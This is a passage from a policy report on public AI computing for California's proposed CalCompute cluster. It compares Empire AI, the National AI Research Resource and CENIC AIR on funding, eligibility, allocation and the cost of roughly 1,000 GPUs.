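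In 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed another $90 million of state capital for Empire AI, alongside $50 million from new members and $25 million over ten years from the State University of New York, according to Empire AI's *Press Releases*. By August 2026, total public and private funding exceeded $500 million and the project had ten member institutions, according to *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), from the governor's office. The members include the state and city university systems, Columbia, Cornell and New York University.

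Two clusters, Alpha and Beta, are running. Columbia University's *Empire AI* lists 192 GPUs across 24 machines in Alpha and 288 newer GPUs in Beta, which came fully online in August 2026. Together they have 480 GPUs, about one for every 730 that Meta planned to acquire in 2024, though Beta's chips are considerably faster than the ones Meta was buying then.

Alpha has supported more than 130 projects. When Beta opened, over 300 projects were waiting to use it, more than the number of GPUs it had. A third phase, Gamma, needs a new building. In December 2025, HR&Advisors' *Empire AI Impact Analysis* (2025) projected that Gamma would arrive in 2027, but officials did not break ground until 19 November 2026, and University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026) gives late summer 2028 as the opening date.

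Empire AI measures use in service units. An hour on one Alpha GPU counts as one unit, and an hour on a Beta GPU counts as two. Each institution gets 700,000 units a year, enough to keep about 40 Beta GPUs running all year. A Columbia project can ask for up to 2,000 units at first, enough to run one of Alpha's eight-GPU machines for ten days.

That can still change what a small laboratory is able to do. Thomas Grant, who studies proteins at the University at Buffalo, told HR&A Advisors that one round of training used to take his team three months on a few GPUs and now takes a day or two. Empire AI's experience therefore supports the claims that universities lack compute and that a shared cluster helps.

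Empire AI supports the other claims much less. It serves researchers at its member institutions, and Columbia accepts proposals only from full-time staff who are eligible to lead research. Startups cannot apply through Columbia, even though the SB 53 letter cited New York's cluster to support building one for academics and startups. Britain's Archer2 supercomputer does serve both academics and industry. Empire AI has also done little to disperse market power. It frees some researchers from relying on the big cloud companies, but its Beta system uses Nvidia hardware and software.

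The evidence on safety research is mixed. One of the projects HR&A Advisors profiled, led by Kilian Weinberger at Cornell, aims to make language models easier to control. But researchers who want to test leading AI companies' unreleased models need the companies' permission as well as GPUs, and a public cluster can provide only the GPUs.

### The National AI Research Resource

The federal government instead connects researchers with computers that federal agencies, universities and companies already own, through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NSF leads NAIRR, which began as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 projects and had over 25 private partners, according to NSF.

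*The NAIRR Pilot*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, estimated that the pilot had the computing capacity of roughly 5,000 H100s, the GPU that makes up most of Alpha. Projects could use only part of that capacity. CSET estimated their combined allocation at about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which is about 3 percent of the 10^26 operations at which SB 53's rules for a single large model begin.

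Applicants to the NAIRR Pilot write a proposal of up to three pages, and at least two reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly round, according to NAIRR Pilot (2025) slides. A committee then matches successful projects to machines and may reduce the amount requested. Every provider, including the companies, has a representative on that committee, but applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask that private partners not see their proposals. California could adopt that rule if CalCompute accepted corporate donations.

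NAIRR is also more open to business than Empire AI. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists startups and small businesses with federal grants among eligible applicants. A startup funded only by investors would not meet that condition, and some machines have narrower rules.

Demand for NAIRR resources has exceeded what the program approved, but it is unclear by how much. The NAIRR Pilot reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects in slides with data from early 2025. Some of the other 250 or so requests may have been weak or still under review, so the gap may overstate unmet need. The same slides put use of partners' resources at 80 percent. The unused capacity suggests that part of the difficulty was matching researchers to suitable machines.

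GovExec (2026) reported that the pilot, which was due to expire in January 2026, is becoming permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF has awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center at UC San Diego. The money is for coordination, user support and a national portal.

NSF's separate $100 million programme for state and regional AI hubs does not pay for computers either. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) offers each hub $4 million to $12 million over five years for staff, training and coordination, but hubs must get the money for computing elsewhere. NSF will make only one award per state or region. An unfunded CalCompute would add little to a California bid, though the state's universities could apply with machines they already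 have or are acquiring. The first deadline passed on 4 November 2026, and the next is a year later.

### CENIC AIR and the universities' own data centres

California already has a shared academic computing system, CENIC AIR, which was built without CalCompute. CENIC, the nonprofit that runs the state's education and research network, operates it with the San Diego Supercomputer Center. *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the system had 1,044 GPUs at more than 20 campuses in March 2026. The colleges own the equipment and keep it in their own data centres, while CENIC and the San Diego centre handle operations, security and support.

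This arrangement addresses the shortage of skilled staff. Frank Würthwein, who directs the San Diego centre, argues that only 14 of California's more than 400 colleges and universities could plausibly afford a team to run their own AI infrastructure. He has an interest in making this argument because his centre supplies that service, but a community college would struggle to hire such a team.

CENIC AIR has more than twice as many GPUs as Empire AI, but the totals are a poor guide to what each system can do. Bruch does not say which models CENIC AIR's GPUs are, and they may be much older than Beta's. They are also spread over many sites, with an average of about 50 or fewer per campus. This suits teaching and many small research jobs, but not training one large model, because the GPUs would have to exchange data constantly over long distances.

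The universities may soon add more, and the options Echelman reported in November include new data centres and in-house alternatives to ChatGPT. According to the story in inewsource, the community colleges want $21 million from the state next year for an AI network that relies less on commercial providers. UC has no formal proposal yet, and California State University described its talks with the other two systems as "initial conversations". UC San Diego already runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, on UC-controlled machines alongside commercial services.

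The main argument for these plans is cost, as Whalen (2026) also noted in *Why are California universities building data centers?* UC's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum of $10 per user per month. At that rate, licences for all 2.2 million community college students would cost $264 million a year. This comparison overstates the savings from the colleges' plan, because the colleges could negotiate a lower price, many students would not use a licence, and open models may perform less well. Even so, the difference in cost is large enough to make the proposal worth examining.

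A campus chatbot answers many short requests, while researchers often need a block of GPUs for days. The same data centre could do both, but the community colleges' request, which has a price and an identifiable group of users, may compete with CalCompute for money in the 2027–28 budget.

| | CalCompute | Empire AI | NAIRR | CENIC AIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | None appropriated | Over $500 million, public and private | $35 million over five years for the operations centre; partners contribute computing | Colleges invest in hardware |
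| Owner | Public body, preferably UC | Consortium of research institutions | Agencies, universities and companies keep their own machines | Each college owns its equipment |
| Eligible users | Undecided | Researchers at member institutions | US researchers and educators; some startups | Participating campuses |
| Allocation | Consortium to recommend a process | Yearly share for each institution, then project requests | Peer review, then matching to machines | Campuses share a centrally operated system |
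| Status | Unbuilt | Two clusters running; permanent building due in 2028 | Pilot becoming permanent | 1,044 GPUs in March 2026 |

### What 1,000 GPUs might cost

Beta's price allows a rough estimate of what CalCompute would cost. Hochul's office puts it at $40 million for 288 GPUs, or about $139,000 per GPU. That is well above the price of a chip alone, presumably because the $40 million includes networking, storage and other machines. At the same rate, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would cost $139 million, more than 50 times GovOps's $2.5 million estimate for planning.

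The figure excludes the building. Gamma's building has a construction budget of $74.5 million and will use up to five megawatts at first (Obando, 2026, *Gilbane breaks ground on $74.5M Empire AI New York data center*). HR&A Advisors had estimated $140 million for the whole Gamma phase, so the building could account for about half of that estimate. CalCompute could avoid much of this cost if a UC campus had a suitable data centre with spare power.

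The estimate also omits electricity, staff and hardware replacement. If each GPU and its share of the cooling drew two kilowatts, and power cost 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, 1,000 GPUs would use about $3.5 million of electricity a year. Replacing the hardware every five years would cost an average of $28 million a year at today's price. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they suggest that the Legislature should worry more about the cost of replacement than the cost of electricity.

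The hardware alone costs about $3.20 per GPU-hour when spread over five years of constant use. That cost would double if the GPUs were busy only half the time. Empire AI values an hour on a Beta GPU at $1, and Columbia pays half of that for its researchers. State and donor subsidies keep this price low, so it does not show that public ownership is cheaper than renting.

### Objections to a public cluster

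The companies and trade groups that opposed SB 53 said little about CalCompute, so the Legislature has heard few arguments against it. A request for construction money would raise several obvious problems.

Cost is the most immediate concern. In their August 2025 letter, the sponsors replied that the CalCompute provisions added no cost by themselves, but this answer does not help a legislator decide whether to fund the cluster.

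In an analysis for Friends of Empire AI, a group that supports the project, HR&A Advisors projected that New York's investment would add $2.7 billion in research productivity over ten years, more than five times the amount invested. It estimated that three New York industries spend about $22 billion a year on research, then applied a 1.2 percentage point productivity gain that other researchers had projected for AI in general. The calculation assumes that tools from Empire AI become standard across those industries. It does not measure what the cluster has achieved, so California should not use the ratio to justify CalCompute.

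Hardware also ages quickly. Beta has fewer than three times as many GPUs as Alpha had at launch but 11 times the training capacity, so capacity per GPU rose about fourfold in less than two years. New York has responded by buying in phases, which limits how much of the system becomes outdated at once. Older GPUs remain useful for teaching and smaller experiments, as long as the state keeps paying for new ones.

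Scale is a harder problem for some of the supporters' claims. If each GPU performed about 10^15 useful operations a second, a 1,000-GPU cluster would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations. At that size, CalCompute could not train a model to rival those of the leading companies. Foster replies that a public option would complement private providers, not replace them. This is persuasive for university research such as Grant's, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise to disrupt three of the world's largest companies.

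Power use will probably attract more attention than it did in 2025. In July 2026 Hochul paused some state permits for very large new data centres, but exempted facilities used mainly for research. Empire AI's defenders point to hydropower, cooling with outside air, and a plan to heat campus buildings with waste heat. Some of these advantages depend on Buffalo's climate and power supply. But on the assumptions above, 1,000 GPUs would draw only two megawatts, so the site matters more than any effect on California's total demand.

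Buying commercial computing time for researchers is the alternative that deserves the closest look. It would be quicker, require no building and leave the risk of outdated hardware with the provider. NAIRR already uses some donated commercial time. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), the cloud company Voltage Park pledged a million hours on H100 GPUs, equivalent to about 114 GPUs running for a year.

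Grant objects that large blocks of commercial GPUs are hard to get and expensive. His experience is a reason to ask providers for firm offers, since prices and availability change quickly. For a cluster like Beta, the hardware alone costs about $3.20 per GPU-hour even at constant use, so a reliable offer below that would be cheaper than owning, before counting the building, power or staff. But CalCompute could not rely mainly on such an offer, because SB 53 requires an owned platform. The Legislature would have to change that requirement or fund the computing time through another programme.
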